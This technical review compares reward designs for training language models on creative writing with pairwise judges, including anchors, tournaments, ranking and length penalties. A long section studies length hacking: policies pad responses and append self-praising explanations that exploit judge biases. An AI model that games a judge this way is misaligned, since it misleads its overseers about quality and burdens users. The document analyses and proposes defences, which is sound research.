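If the judge is consistent, a fixed anchor is more informative than a random peer when the policy beats the anchor between about 21% and 79% of the time. Outside that range, the peer is more informative.

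The two teams may have reached different conclusions because their policies improved by different amounts. In the best RRC run, the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 27.4% to 41.3%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the final policy would beat its starting version about 65% of the time. If the frozen model was that starting version, its texts were still good anchors at the end of training.

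In Writing-Zero, the score from the separate evaluation model rose from 1.23 for the base model to 3.84. If those points follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the trained policy would beat the base model about 93% of the time. Two of the policy's responses, each compared with an anchor from the base model, would get different results in only 13% of pairs. These are rough estimates from averages, and a policy can start beating its anchor almost every time on one prompt long before it does on another. But they suggest that frozen anchors suit short runs from a model that already follows instructions, and that peer anchors suit long runs from a weak model.

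### Is a moving target harmful?

Wang and colleagues support their objection to current-policy anchors with a proof. They write the gradient of the policy's expected reward as a sum of two terms. The first makes winning responses more likely. The second, which they call baseline drift, appears because changing the policy also changes the anchors, and it is zero when the anchors are frozen.

The proof is a weaker objection to peer anchors than it seems. A policy's expected win rate against itself is always one half, so the two terms of the full gradient cancel to zero. But methods such as BRPO follow only the first term, because they treat the judge's verdicts as fixed numbers when they compute the update.

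The same card can still earn +1 early in training and −1 later, but GRPO and BRPO use only rewards from the current group. Wang and colleagues also argue that the moving baseline makes updates noisier and training less stable, but they ran no experiment that changed only the source of the anchors.

### Replacing an anchor after it loses

*Writing-RL* avoids choosing between a frozen anchor and a peer by giving each prompt a series of anchors of increasing quality. Before training, the policy and four other models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1) each answer the prompt. *Writing-RL* then sorts the five answers from worst to best, using scores from a judge trained to evaluate writing.

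Training then works as follows:

1. The policy writes a response to the prompt.
2. Qwen-Plus, acting as the judge, compares it with the weakest of the five references.
3. The response gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.
4. After a win, the next stronger reference takes over for that prompt. After a tie or a loss, the old one stays.

Each prompt moves to stronger references at its own pace. The policy's business letters might already be compared with the strongest reference, while its farewell cards are still compared with the first one until they beat it. Including the policy's own early answer among the references ensures that the policy can win some comparisons from the start.

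The judge always reads the policy's response second. Judges tend to favour the first text, so the researchers expect this order to put the response at a disadvantage, and they chose it to make winning harder. It also means they don't have to judge every pair twice. Because every response has the same disadvantage, the effect is much like using a slightly stronger anchor.

The algorithm moves up to a stronger reference after a single win and never moves back down. If the policy beats a reference only 20% of the time, it still has a 67% chance of winning at least once in five attempts, so a lucky verdict can bring in the next reference too early. The series also ends after five references, so a policy that keeps improving could eventually surpass the last one.

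The researchers tested fixed references of different strengths on WritingBench, scored here out of 100. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from examples of good writing.

| Fixed reference | WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| Text by the policy itself | 86.80 |
| Text by Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Text by DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
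| Best available text for each prompt | 82.51 |

The strongest references did the most harm, leaving the policy worse than before training. *Writing-RL* attributes this to the policy's lack of wins early in training. By the same formula as before, an anchor that the policy beats 5% of the time is as uninformative as one it beats 95% of the time.

The weakest references, frozen texts generated by the policy itself, did surprisingly well. Training with them produced a score only 0.18 points below the best result with a fixed reference, and repeated evaluations of similar models varied by about 0.2 points. According to the paper, self-generated texts stop being useful once the policy beats them easily, but they were good enough in a run of this length. This result supports Wang and colleagues' choice more than their theory does.

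Changing the reference during training gave a small further gain. The average score across three writing benchmarks was 82.17 before reinforcement learning, 83.41 with references in mixed order, 83.83 with a fixed two-stage schedule and 84.49 with a schedule that adapted to each prompt. The last two had standard deviations of 0.54 and 0.37, so the evidence that adapting to each prompt beats a fixed schedule is weak.

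The references also cost money. Building the dataset took about $609 in commercial model fees and 76 GPU hours, while the judge cost about $54 per training run. A peer anchor adds no cost because the policy already generates the group for training.

### Using a strong text throughout

In *R²-Write*, another Alibaba team (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used very strong references successfully, although *Writing-RL*'s results seem to rule them out. They trained a model to find faults in its draft and revise it while reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 compared the final answer with a high-quality reference, using criteria written for that prompt, and awarded 1, 0.5 or 0.

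To select difficult prompts, they had a 30-billion-parameter model answer each prompt, scored its answer and the reference, and kept the prompts where the reference had the largest lead. The policies they trained were smaller, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench rose from 71.84 to 78.42 with this comparison alone, before the team added training on revised drafts, even though one would expect it to win few comparisons against these references.

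The studies differ in their judges, references, criteria and starting models, so it isn't clear why one policy got worse and the other improved. Detailed criteria may have helped the judge recognise partial success and call more ties. The policy in *R²-Write* also started much lower, so it had more room to improve.

The full method adds a reward for the revisions, but only if the answer at least ties with the reference:

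total reward = α × answer reward + (1 − α) × revision reward

The revision reward lies between −1 and +1, and α sets the balance between it and the reward for the final answer. Withholding the revision reward from losing answers stops the policy from earning points for elaborate revisions that lead to a bad answer. However, it also means that the policy can score lower by matching the reference than by losing to it. With α = 0.5, an answer that ties with the reference but contains only poor revisions gets 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, while a losing answer gets 0.

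Both studies also compared pairwise rewards with scores for single responses. Using pairwise rewards raised the policy's score from 84.50 to 86.98 in *Writing-RL*. In *R²-Write*, it raised the score from 73.42 to 78.42 with PPO and from 75.20 to 77.87 with GRPO. But only the pairwise judge saw the reference, so the gain may come from the additional text rather than the comparison. A judge that read the reference and then scored the response might have done just as well.

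### More opponents for each response

RRC compares each response with several other texts and counts its wins. One version compares every response with every other response in its group. The other compares every response with the same set of texts from a frozen model. The reward is the number of wins times a constant.

Counting wins lets the reward take more than two values. Suppose four farewell cards have true qualities of 9, 8.9, 3 and 2.8, and the judge makes no mistakes. If the judge compares every pair, the cards win 3, 2, 1 and 0 times. GRPO turns these counts into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as if the cards were evenly spaced in quality. If the judge instead compares each card with eight fixed anchors, with qualities of 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 8.5, the cards win 8, 8, 2 and 2 times, and their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A ranking within the group gives only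 the cards' order, but fixed anchors can also show that two cards are close in quality.

Wang and colleagues list this as a goal of their method and claim that both versions achieve it. With a consistent judge, only the version with fixed anchors does, and only if the anchors vary enough in quality. Eight anchors from one frozen model may be nearly as alike as eight responses from one policy.

The test of the method used judges trained on 40,500 human comparisons that came with written reasons. The judges supplied rewards for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which wrote eight responses to each prompt. In the baseline, the judge compared each response with the text the Llama model produces when it always picks the most probable next token. The reward was the judge's probability that the response would win.

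Such probabilities carry little more information than a plain verdict, because a judge that has written out its reasoning usually assigns its conclusion a probability close to 1. In a related test with a judge that was given one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

These results use an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasons before it answers. The numbers of judge calls follow from the paper's formulas.

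| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 8 | 8.2 hours | 33.2% |
| Token probability, one reference | 8 | 10.5 hours | 35.8% |
| All pairs | 28 | 13.2 hours | 38.7% |
| Eight frozen anchors | 64 | 10.6 hours | 39.4% |
| All pairs, eight votes | 224 | 15.2 hours | 40.0% |
| Eight frozen anchors, eight votes | 512 | 11.8 hours | 41.3% |

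Wang and colleagues present frozen anchors as the option that takes less compute, but comparing eight responses with eight anchors takes more than twice as many calls as comparing all pairs of responses. They also describe the compute for all pairs as growing in proportion to m log m, where m is the number of responses, but their formula, m(m − 1)/2, grows with the square of m.

The training times don't follow the number of calls either. The run with 512 calls per prompt finished sooner than the all-pairs run, which made 28. Wang and colleagues attribute this to generating the anchors in advance, which took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. But comparing all pairs requires no anchors, so this can't explain why that run took longer. The times are for these runs on this hardware and are a poor guide to how long either method would take elsewhere.

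The benchmarks are also a poor measure of creative writing. AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 general chat requests, and the other tests cover chat, knowledge and mathematics. The paper includes sample lyrics for a rock song but reports no separate score for creative work.

### Peers against frozen texts

The two versions of RRC come close to a direct test of the dispute over anchors. One compares each of eight responses with the other seven, all written by the current policy. The other compares each response with eight frozen anchors, which never change. If it did serious harm for the comparison responses to change during training, the version with frozen anchors should perform clearly better.

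Wang and colleagues compared the two versions without extra votes in six settings, which differed in the policy, the size of the judge and whether the policy reasoned first. On AlpacaEval 2.0, frozen anchors were ahead in three settings and behind in three, with an average difference close to zero. On WildBench, another set of chat requests, they led in five of the six settings, by 1.2 points on average. But frozen anchors also used more than twice as many judge calls, which could explain a lead of that size.

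The increase from 35.8% to 39.4% doesn't settle the question, because three things changed at once. The baseline used one reference instead of eight, took it from the current policy instead of a frozen model, and used probabilities instead of wins. A cleaner experiment would keep the judge and the number of references the same and vary only where the references come from.

To check whether the gain came just from calling the judge more often, Wang and colleagues gave the baseline extra calls and combined the results, this time with a 3-billion-parameter judge.

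| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| One reference, majority vote | 32.8% | 52.1 |
| One reference, averaged probabilities | 30.1% | 51.4 |
| All pairs | 36.4% | 55.6 |
| Eight frozen anchors | 35.8% | 56.8 |

The paper describes all four methods as using the same number of calls, which can't be quite right, since comparing all pairs takes 28 calls and using eight anchors takes 64. The result is still useful. Comparing each response with different opponents seems to help more than repeating the comparison with the same one. Repetition reduces the noise in the judge's verdict, but a single opponent still splits the group into only two parts.

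This suggests drawing a few peer anchors instead of one, which none of these papers tested. With three anchors in a group of 16, the judge makes 42 comparisons, about a third as many as comparing all pairs. If its verdicts are consistent, at least one anchor falls between a given pair of the other responses 60% of the time, compared with 33% for a single anchor. Three anchors would therefore provide most of the benefit of extra opponents.

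The evidence that extra votes help is weaker. Eight votes raised the frozen-anchor result from 39.4% to 41.3% with a policy that reasoned first, but lowered it from 35.2% to 34.8% with one that answered directly. A win rate on 805 prompts has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so both changes could be mostly noise.

Results improved with more anchors, but eight or 16 gave most of the gain, and with 256 they levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect that so many texts from one model become redundant.

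### When the verdicts form a circle

Comparing all pairs can reveal contradictions that the other methods never notice. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair of three farewell cards:

- A beats B by 7 votes to 1
- B beats C by 6 votes to 2
- C beats A by 5 votes to 3

Each card wins one comparison and loses one. Counting wins gives all three the same reward, which provides no training signal for GRPO, although the votes are far from even.

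RRC resolves such cycles with the Kemeny rule, a method from voting theory. The rule counts how many individual votes agree with each possible ranking and picks the one with the highest count. The ranking A, B, C agrees with the 7 votes for A over B, the 6 for B over C and the 3 for A over C, for a total of 16.

| Ranking | Votes that agree | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 7 + 6 + 3 | 16 |
| C, A, B | 7 + 5 + 2 | 14 |
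| A, C, B | 7 + 3 + 2 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 6 + 5 + 1 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 6 + 3 + 1 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 5 + 2 + 1 | 8 |

The winning order is A, B, C. The rule in effect reverses the closest result, C's 5–3 win over A. Card A now counts as beating two cards, B one and C none, so GRPO can learn from the group again.

Checking every ranking becomes impractical as the number of responses grows. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings, and 16 have about 21 trillion. Wang and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that settles the most lopsided pair first and skips any later verdict that would create a cycle. Here it puts A above B, then B above C, so it skips the 5–3 verdict that would put C above A. The shortcut finds the same ranking as the full search in this example, but it doesn't always.

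Removing this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2.0 result by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 points with the larger one. Both changes are about as small as the effect of extra votes, though results on a knowledge test also fell, by 1.3 and 1.5 points.

The rule works best when cycles come from random errors, because the closest verdict is then the one most likely to be wrong. It can't help when the cycle is balanced. If each card beats the next by 5 votes to 3, the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each agree with 13 votes, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The same happens if the judge votes only once per pair. When readers have different tastes, three equal rewards may be more accurate, and forcing a ranking would teach the policy a preference that its readers don't share.

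A single anchor hides the problem, because the judge never compares the other responses with one another. A tournament hides it too. With these three cards, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If two of them play a first match and the winner meets the third, the card that sat out the first match always wins. For example, if A and B play first, A wins and then loses to C.

### Knockout tournaments

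A tournament is meant to give most of the information you would get from comparing all pairs, with only as many comparisons as a single anchor needs. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used one to train a model that searches the web and writes research reports. The policy writes eight reports on the same question, the algorithm pairs them at random, and the winners go on to the next round. A report gets one point per win, so the champion gets 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the other two semi-finalists 1 each, and the four first-round losers 0.

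One tournament among eight reports takes only seven comparisons, but the results depend heavily on the draw. The second-best report has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and being eliminated without a win. Wrong verdicts make the results even less reliable. If a judge were right 57.5% of the time, like Writing-Zero's judge on creative pairs, the best of 16 responses would win all four of its matches only 11% of the time, compared with 6% if the winner were picked at random.

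Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the tournament with new random pairings and add up the points. They also tried a version in which the judge reads four reports at once and picks two to advance. In both versions, they rescale the points from 0 to 1 within the group and pass them to GRPO.

For comparison, they trained a policy on each report's win rate over all 28 pairs. They based this method on ArenaRL, another 2026 method for training agents on open-ended tasks. But ArenaRL's title describes tournament-based ranking, so the all-pairs result is weak evidence of how well ArenaRL itself works.

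The table below shows results on Deep Research Bench, a test of long research reports, after one pass through the training data. The tournaments compare two reports at a time.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11.5 hours | 38.98 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.40 |
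| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.01 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.33 |

Three tournaments scored 6 points higher than comparing all pairs, with a quarter fewer judge calls. This is surprising because the judge sees every possible match when comparing all pairs, but only some of them in tournaments. Adding a fourth tournament should also have made the rewards more accurate, but the score fell by 6 points.

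Results after the second pass suggest that much of this is noise. The score with three tournaments fell from 52.28 to 47.81, while the score with four rose from 46.33 to 55.04. The highest score, 55.09, came from eight tournaments with four reports per comparison. That is 4.52 points above the score for comparing all pairs (50.57), which Yang and colleagues treat as the strongest alternative, but GDPO, a baseline of theirs that scores reports separately, had reached 50.71.

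The reported gain also comes from comparing the best of ten tournament settings with a single all-pairs run. The ten settings averaged 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, about 1 point above the all-pairs run each time. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied the rewards and judged the reports in these tests, so the scores partly measure how well each policy learned to write reports that model scores highly. Tournaments look like a reasonable way to reduce the number of judge calls, but there is little evidence that they produce better policies than all pairs.

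Fewer calls also don't guarantee a faster run. One tournament made seven calls and took nearly 60 hours, while separate scoring made about as many calls and took less than 12 hours. A tournament's rounds must run in order, whereas the judge can score reports separately or compare all pairs in parallel. Comparing all pairs still took the longest, so waiting between rounds can't explain all the differences in running time.

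### Is it the ranking or the judge?

Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues kept the judge model the same in their main comparisons, but changed which texts it read as well as how its verdicts became rewards. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, isolate the effect of ranking. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), can take the scores of an ordinary scalar reward model and replace them with ranks. The judge stays the same, and the best of G responses gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them:

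reward = (G − rank) / (G − 1)

GRPO already removes the mean and scale of the scores, so converting them to ranks changes only the spacing between them. This matters most when one score is extreme, as when four cards score 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 12.

| Score | Advantage from scores | Advantage from ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | −0.61 | −1.34 |
| 5.1 | −0.58 | −0.45 |
| 5.2 | −0.54 | +0.45 |
| 12 | +1.73 | +1.34 |

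An update based on scores treats the three lower cards almost alike, while one based on ranks makes the 5.2 card more likely and the 5.0 card much less likely. Ranking is better if the small differences are real and the 12 is a fluke. If the 12 card really is far better and the other differences are noise, ranking discards the size of its lead and amplifies the noise.

Niu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with two scalar reward models and tested it on WritingBench. The last row shows the result with their own new judge, which ranks four responses together.

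| Judge | Reward from scores | Reward from ranks | Gain from ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 72.88 | 73.64 | +0.76 |
| URM, 8 billion parameters | 73.12 | 74.71 | +1.59 |
| New ranking judge | – | 81.33 | – |

The model scored 70.90 before reinforcement learning. Ranking the same scores helped a little, while changing the judge raised the result 6.6 points above the better of the two rank-based runs. In literature and arts, the part of the benchmark closest to creative writing, ranks added only 0.13 points with Skywork and 1.80 with URM. Training with the new judge brought the score there to 75.90, 5 points more than URM with ranks.

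In its general form, RLRR also sorts responses into broad length bands and places shorter ones first. If the writing runs used this rule, some of the small gain from ranking could come from favouring shorter texts.

The new judge's larger gain doesn't prove that reading several responses together is better. Niu and colleagues trained it on rankings of responses from models of different sizes, so it differs from the scalar models in its training data as well as its design. It also never ranks a whole group at once. It ranks eight responses as two separate sets of four, so responses in different sets are never compared directly. Training a scalar model on the same rankings would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of comparing responses side by side.

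## Do pairwise judges prevent length hacking?

Jia and colleagues present Writing-Zero partly as a remedy for padding. To measure it, they had three models answer an internal set of creative writing prompts and recorded the average length of the responses and of the unnecessary explanations in them. One model was trained with a scalar reward model and GRPO, one was Writing-Zero, and one was trained only to imitate example responses.

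| Model | Mean response length | Mean explanation length | Explanation's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model and GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 22% |
| Writing-Zero (pairwise judge and BRPO) | 1,292 | 58 | 4% |
| Supervised model | 1,251 | 125 | 10% |

The scalar-trained policy wrote 45% more than Writing-Zero. Explanations account for 359 units of the 580-unit difference, and a longer main text accounts for the rest. Writing-Zero also wrote less than half as much explanation as the supervised model, although its responses were slightly longer overall.

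The paper doesn't say whether the unit is characters or tokens, or how the team separated explanations from the rest. It also gives no length for the base model before training, so the table can't show how much each run changed the length. Jia and colleagues noticed early in training that some of the scalar run's responses had become unreadable gibberish, so part of the 1,872 may come from this breakdown rather than from padding that the reward model scored highly.

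### What the padding looks like

One prompt in the paper asks for a text message that comforts a friend after a recent break-up, using metaphors about food and never mentioning the break-up. The scalar-trained policy puts its message under a heading that calls it emotionally intelligent, then adds an analysis of the metaphors that would not belong in a text to a friend. According to the analysis, the message conveys that feelings take time to digest and strikes the right balance between empathy and boundaries.

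The policy trained with the pairwise judge leaves out the notes and writes only the message, which offers soup, chocolate, hotpot and milk tea. But its message is about 50% longer than the other one, at roughly 230 Chinese characters compared with 150.

The pairwise-trained policy doesn't always leave out explanations, either. It includes them in two of the three such pairs of outputs that the paper prints. One is the farewell card with its five design notes, and the other is a photo caption alluding to the film *Roman Holiday*. For the caption, the pairwise-trained policy gives one caption, a three-point analysis and a spare caption, while the scalar-trained policy gives five captions and analyses each of them. All these outputs come from policies that started from the supervised model, and the paper reports no average lengths for those policies.

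### Two missing runs

The policies in the table differ in both judge and algorithm, so the table can't show which one reduced the padding.

| | GRPO | BRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 1,872, of which 417 explanation | not reported |
| Pairwise judge | not reported | 1,292, of which 58 explanation |

No run combined the scalar model with BRPO. In such a run, the scalar model would score all 16 responses as before, and each would get +1 or −1 depending on whether its score was higher than a random anchor's. This would need no new judge and hardly any extra computation. If response length ended up at about 1,300, BRPO would be responsible for preventing length hacking.

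The other run would combine the pairwise judge with GRPO. The judge would compare each response with a random peer, and GRPO would normalise the verdicts within the group. Short responses in this run would suggest that the judge causes them. If neither run produced short responses, the effect would require both changes together.

Even with these runs, a difference between the judges could come from their training data instead of their form, because the scalar model was trained on 200,000 pairs and the pairwise judge on about 10,000 selected ones.

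Yang and colleagues came closest to the second run. Their tournaments kept GRPO and the judge model and changed only how they used the judge. They expected absolute scores to invite reward hacking, because a policy can learn to satisfy the easy or stylistic criteria until the scores stop rising. But their policies wrote research reports, which are expected to be thorough. *UniCreative* repeats the claim that comparison reduces verbosity bias, but it cites Writing-Zero among the findings behind its design, so it adds no independent support.

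### Why comparison keeps the incentive

Without those runs, the mechanisms have to be examined one at a time. Suppose a pairwise judge has a slight preference for longer texts. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that card A beats card B would be:

log-odds = (quality A − quality B) + w × (length A − length B)

The weight w measures how strongly the judge favors length. If w is 0.4 per 100 words, a card that is 100 words longer than an equally good rival wins 60% of the time, and its average advantage under BRPO is +0.2.

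A scalar model with the same taste gives the same incentive under GRPO:

score − group mean = (quality − mean quality) + w × (length − mean length)

Subtraction cancels only what the responses have in common, not their difference in length, so comparison alone does nothing against padding. A pairwise judge helps only if its length weight w, relative to its sensitivity to quality, is smaller than the scalar model's.

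A peer anchor also lets length keep increasing. As the policy's cards get longer, so do the anchors, and each extra 100 words raises a card's chance of winning by as much as the last. With a frozen anchor, this gain changes as the cards get longer. The table shows the gain for a frozen anchor of 100 words when the card's quality stays the same.

| Average length of the policy's cards | Gain against an average peer | Gain against the frozen card |
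|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 10 points | 10 points |
| 300 words | 10 points | 8 points |
| 600 words | 10 points | 4 points |
| 1,100 words | 10 points | 0.6 points |

This partly supports Wang and colleagues' argument that a frozen reference keeps the baseline fixed. However, the gain from extra length shrinks only because the policy already wins nearly every comparison, so better writing also stops raising the reward. The ratchet also occurs without peer anchors. In GRPO, the responses that set the group mean get longer as the policy's outputs do, so BRPO inherits this weakness from GRPO.

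What eventually stops the ratchet is that padding makes a text worse. Let x be the excess length in hundreds of words, and suppose the judge's estimate of quality falls by c × x². The policy gains most at the length where

w × x − c × x² is highest, which is at x = w / (2c)

With w = 0.4 and c = 0.2, the cards settle at 100 words too long. Halving w or doubling c reduces the excess to 50 words. A judge can therefore limit padding by giving less weight to length or by detecting sooner that the extra words are bad.

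### A cap on the reward

BRPO does change how much a single padded response can influence the policy. Suppose 15 cards in a group of 16 get a score of 0 and one padded card gets a score of R. With the standard deviation computed as in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), which divides by the group size, GRPO gives:

mean = R / 16

standard deviation = R × √15 / 16

advantage of the padded card = (R − R/16) / (R × √15 / 16) = √15 ≈ 3.87

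R cancels out, so the padded card gets 3.87, the most any response in a group of 16 can get, whether it leads by 5 points or by 0.05. The other 15 cards get −0.26 each. Under BRPO, the padded card gets +1, as does every other card that beats the anchor.

The cap exists because BRPO uses verdicts directly as advantages, not because the judge is pairwise. If GRPO normalised the judge's verdicts and only one response had won, that response would again have an advantage of 3.87, though BRPO's filter would have discarded such a one-sided group.

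So BRPO should slow the spread of a trick the policy has just discovered. This protection fades as the trick becomes common. Once eight of the 16 cards are padded, GRPO's advantages for the same scores are also only +1 and −1. The cap doesn't change the direction of the update, since a padded card that wins still gets the highest reward. It also slows good discoveries as much as bad ones, because a brilliant card gets only +1 too.

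### When the critique notices the padding

A judge that writes out its reasoning can object to padding explicitly. In the published critique of the two ant essays, for example, the judge gave the weaker essay 6 for language, partly because the essay kept repeating how important the process is.

The template that Jia and colleagues gave the judge has no criterion for length, but two of its general criteria can reward or penalize it. A response with some unnecessary information scores 6 to 8 for relevance instead of 9 to 10. A response that lacks detail scores 6 to 8 for usefulness, and the top marks go to comprehensive ones. In the ant essay verdict, these two criteria each had 15% of the weight. With those weights, if a judge took 2 points off a farewell card's relevance for its design notes and added 2 points to its usefulness for being thorough, the total would stay the same.

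We can't tell from the judge's training whether it would prevent length hacking. The judge was rewarded only for choosing the text that people had preferred, so training would encourage it to complain about padding only if doing so helped it predict those choices.

The critique is still the most plausible reason explanations shrank so much. A note praising the card above it is easy to identify as something the user didn't ask for, while an extra stanza in the card is harder to fault. That fits the 86% drop in explanations and the drop of only 15% in the remaining text. It also fits the text message, which grew while its notes disappeared. But a scalar model can also learn to mark down notes if enough of the losing responses in its training pairs contain them.

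### Length bias in pairwise judges

Past automatic evaluations give little reason to trust pairwise comparison alone to prevent length hacking. AlpacaEval, a pairwise benchmark, originally favoured long answers. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version that uses a regression to estimate and remove the effect of length on the win rate.

The model with w can be used to correct a win rate for length. If a policy wins 70% of its comparisons with answers 100 words longer than its opponent's, its log-odds of winning are 0.85. Subtracting 0.4 for length leaves 0.45, or a win rate of 61%. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) mentions this correction but describes verbosity bias as a persistent problem.

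Tripathi and colleagues reversed judges' verdicts by rewriting responses, and this worked far more often when judges compared two responses directly than when they scored each one separately. One of the rewrites only made the losing response more elaborate. The judges didn't write a critique before giving their verdicts, so the result doesn't rule out that writing one would have protected them.

Judges that do generate text aren't immune to length hacking either. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists a preference for verbose responses among the known biases of language model judges, and warns that a policy may learn to exploit such biases when the judge supplies its rewards. The appended notes may also score higher because of their formatting, usually numbered lists with bold labels. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style biases of 0.10 to 0.76 before correction and warns that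 they could disadvantage models trained on text with less of this formatting.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges for questions about images, uses a simple measure of length bias:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the longer answer is better and 50% when the shorter one is better has a bias of +30 points. If the longer answer is better in four out of five test pairs, the judge's overall accuracy would still be 74%. The study found a similar effect for informativeness, which often goes with length. Its judges exceeded 65% accuracy when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, but fell to slightly above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%. Writing-Zero does not report its judge's accuracy separately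 for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter one is.

### Longer because better?

A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a judge is biased. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six language model configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers separately. Among answers to the same question, the typical rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge, which looks like a strong preference for long answers.

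Answers by Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 520 characters and those by GPT-5.6 Luna about 230, yet they earned almost the same share of full marks, 0.875 and 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges don't reward length itself, and that longer answers to a question score higher because they cover more of the marking scheme.

This is good evidence against a large bias but can't rule out a small one. No human marked the answers, so Claude's answers could have been slightly worse and made up the difference in score by being longer. The study still casts some doubt on the claim that separate scoring causes length hacking, because these judges scored each answer on its own.

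Its result may not carry over to farewell cards, because most of the questions had an official answer to grade against. When Lin removed the official answers and marking criteria from 12 of the questions, a measure of agreement between judges fell to 0.628, from 0.888 with the official answer alone. Under every condition, the six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another, either because they were equally good or because the judges couldn't tell good prose from bad.

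### Changing the judge or the reward

One remedy is to remove the link between length and winning from the judge's training data. Developers can match the lengths within each pair, but then the term with w is always zero, so training doesn't change w and the judge can keep any length bias it started with. Alternatively, they can let the lengths differ and balance the pairs so that the longer text wins half the time. A judge that relies on length then makes mistakes, and training pushes w towards zero.

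LitBench's Reddit pairs are balanced for length, and *UniCreative* trained its judge partly on them. *CARE* (2026) mentions two general-purpose judges, JudgeLM and Split-and-Merge Judge, whose developers also chose training data to counter length bias.

A judge trained on data balanced for length may still reward padding during reinforcement learning. People wrote the LitBench stories, and few of the stories probably end with a paragraph explaining their own metaphors. A judge trained on them could score a story higher for such a paragraph without favoring longer stories in general. The training pairs should therefore include padded outputs from the kind of policy that the judge will later assess.

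Developers can also change the instructions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests adding a criterion that penalises unnecessary length, or adjusting the scores for length. OpenRS can treat a maximum length as a hard limit.

The most direct remedy is a penalty in the policy's own reward:

reward = judge's reward − λ × (words over the target)

A length penalty needs a target for each prompt, because 300 words is too long for a farewell card and too short for a story. If the penalty's weight λ is too small, padding still raises the reward, and if it is too large, the policy learns to write thin texts that meet the length target. Rewarding only the shortest of the winning responses removes the need for a target, but it also favours brevity even when the prompt calls for a longer text.

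### Making violations costly

*RLMR*, by a Tencent-led team, ties the penalty to what the user asked for. It combines a scalar reward model's writing score with a checklist of the user's requirements, which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes and applies. In the paper's example, the user requests an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that starts with the letter X. The scalar model gives 9.0 to a 16-word slogan and 8.9 to a valid 13-word one, so GRPO with this score alone would reinforce the slogan that exceeds the limit.

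RLMR subtracts a penalty δ from every response that fails the checklist, and makes it just large enough to put all of them below the group's average:

δ = (n × highest score among violators + n × γ − sum of all scores) / (n − k)

Here n is the group size, k is the number of violators and γ, usually 0.5, is the minimum distance of a violator's score below the new average. If the four farewell cards score 2, 5, 6 and 9, and only card D exceeds the user's limit of 60 words, then δ = (4 × 9 + 4 × 0.5 − 22) / 3 = 5.33.

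| Card | Original score | Original advantage | New score | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.4 | 2 | −1.44 |
| B | 5 | −0.2 | 5 | +0.56 |
| C | 6 | +0.2 | 6 | +1.22 |
| D, too long | 9 | +1.4 | 3.67 | −0.33 |

Card D's advantage goes from the largest positive value to a negative one, and C now has the largest. A fixed penalty of 2 points would have left D in first place. Under the rule, D still ranks above A, a valid card, because A is badly written. RLMR discards any group in which every response breaks a rule, because the formula would divide by zero.

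The team tested this on several models, and the results below are for Qwen2.5-32B. WriteEval is the team's own set of 890 Chinese writing prompts. For each prompt, experts chose the best of six answers by leading models of 2025, and Claude 4 Opus compares the tested model's response with that answer. ComplexBench and IFEval test whether a model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | WriteEval win rate | ComplexBench | IFEval |
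|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Writing score only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Checklist only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

When the model was trained on the writing score alone, its average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens and it got worse at following instructions. With RLMR, both the writing score and instruction following improved, and the training curves show that length stayed under control. Part of the improvement in writing comes from a filter that discards uninformative groups. Without the filter, RLMR beat the simple average by only 0.21 on WritingBench (7.34) but by 3.1 points on IFEval (87.14%), so the penalty seems to help mainly with instruction following.

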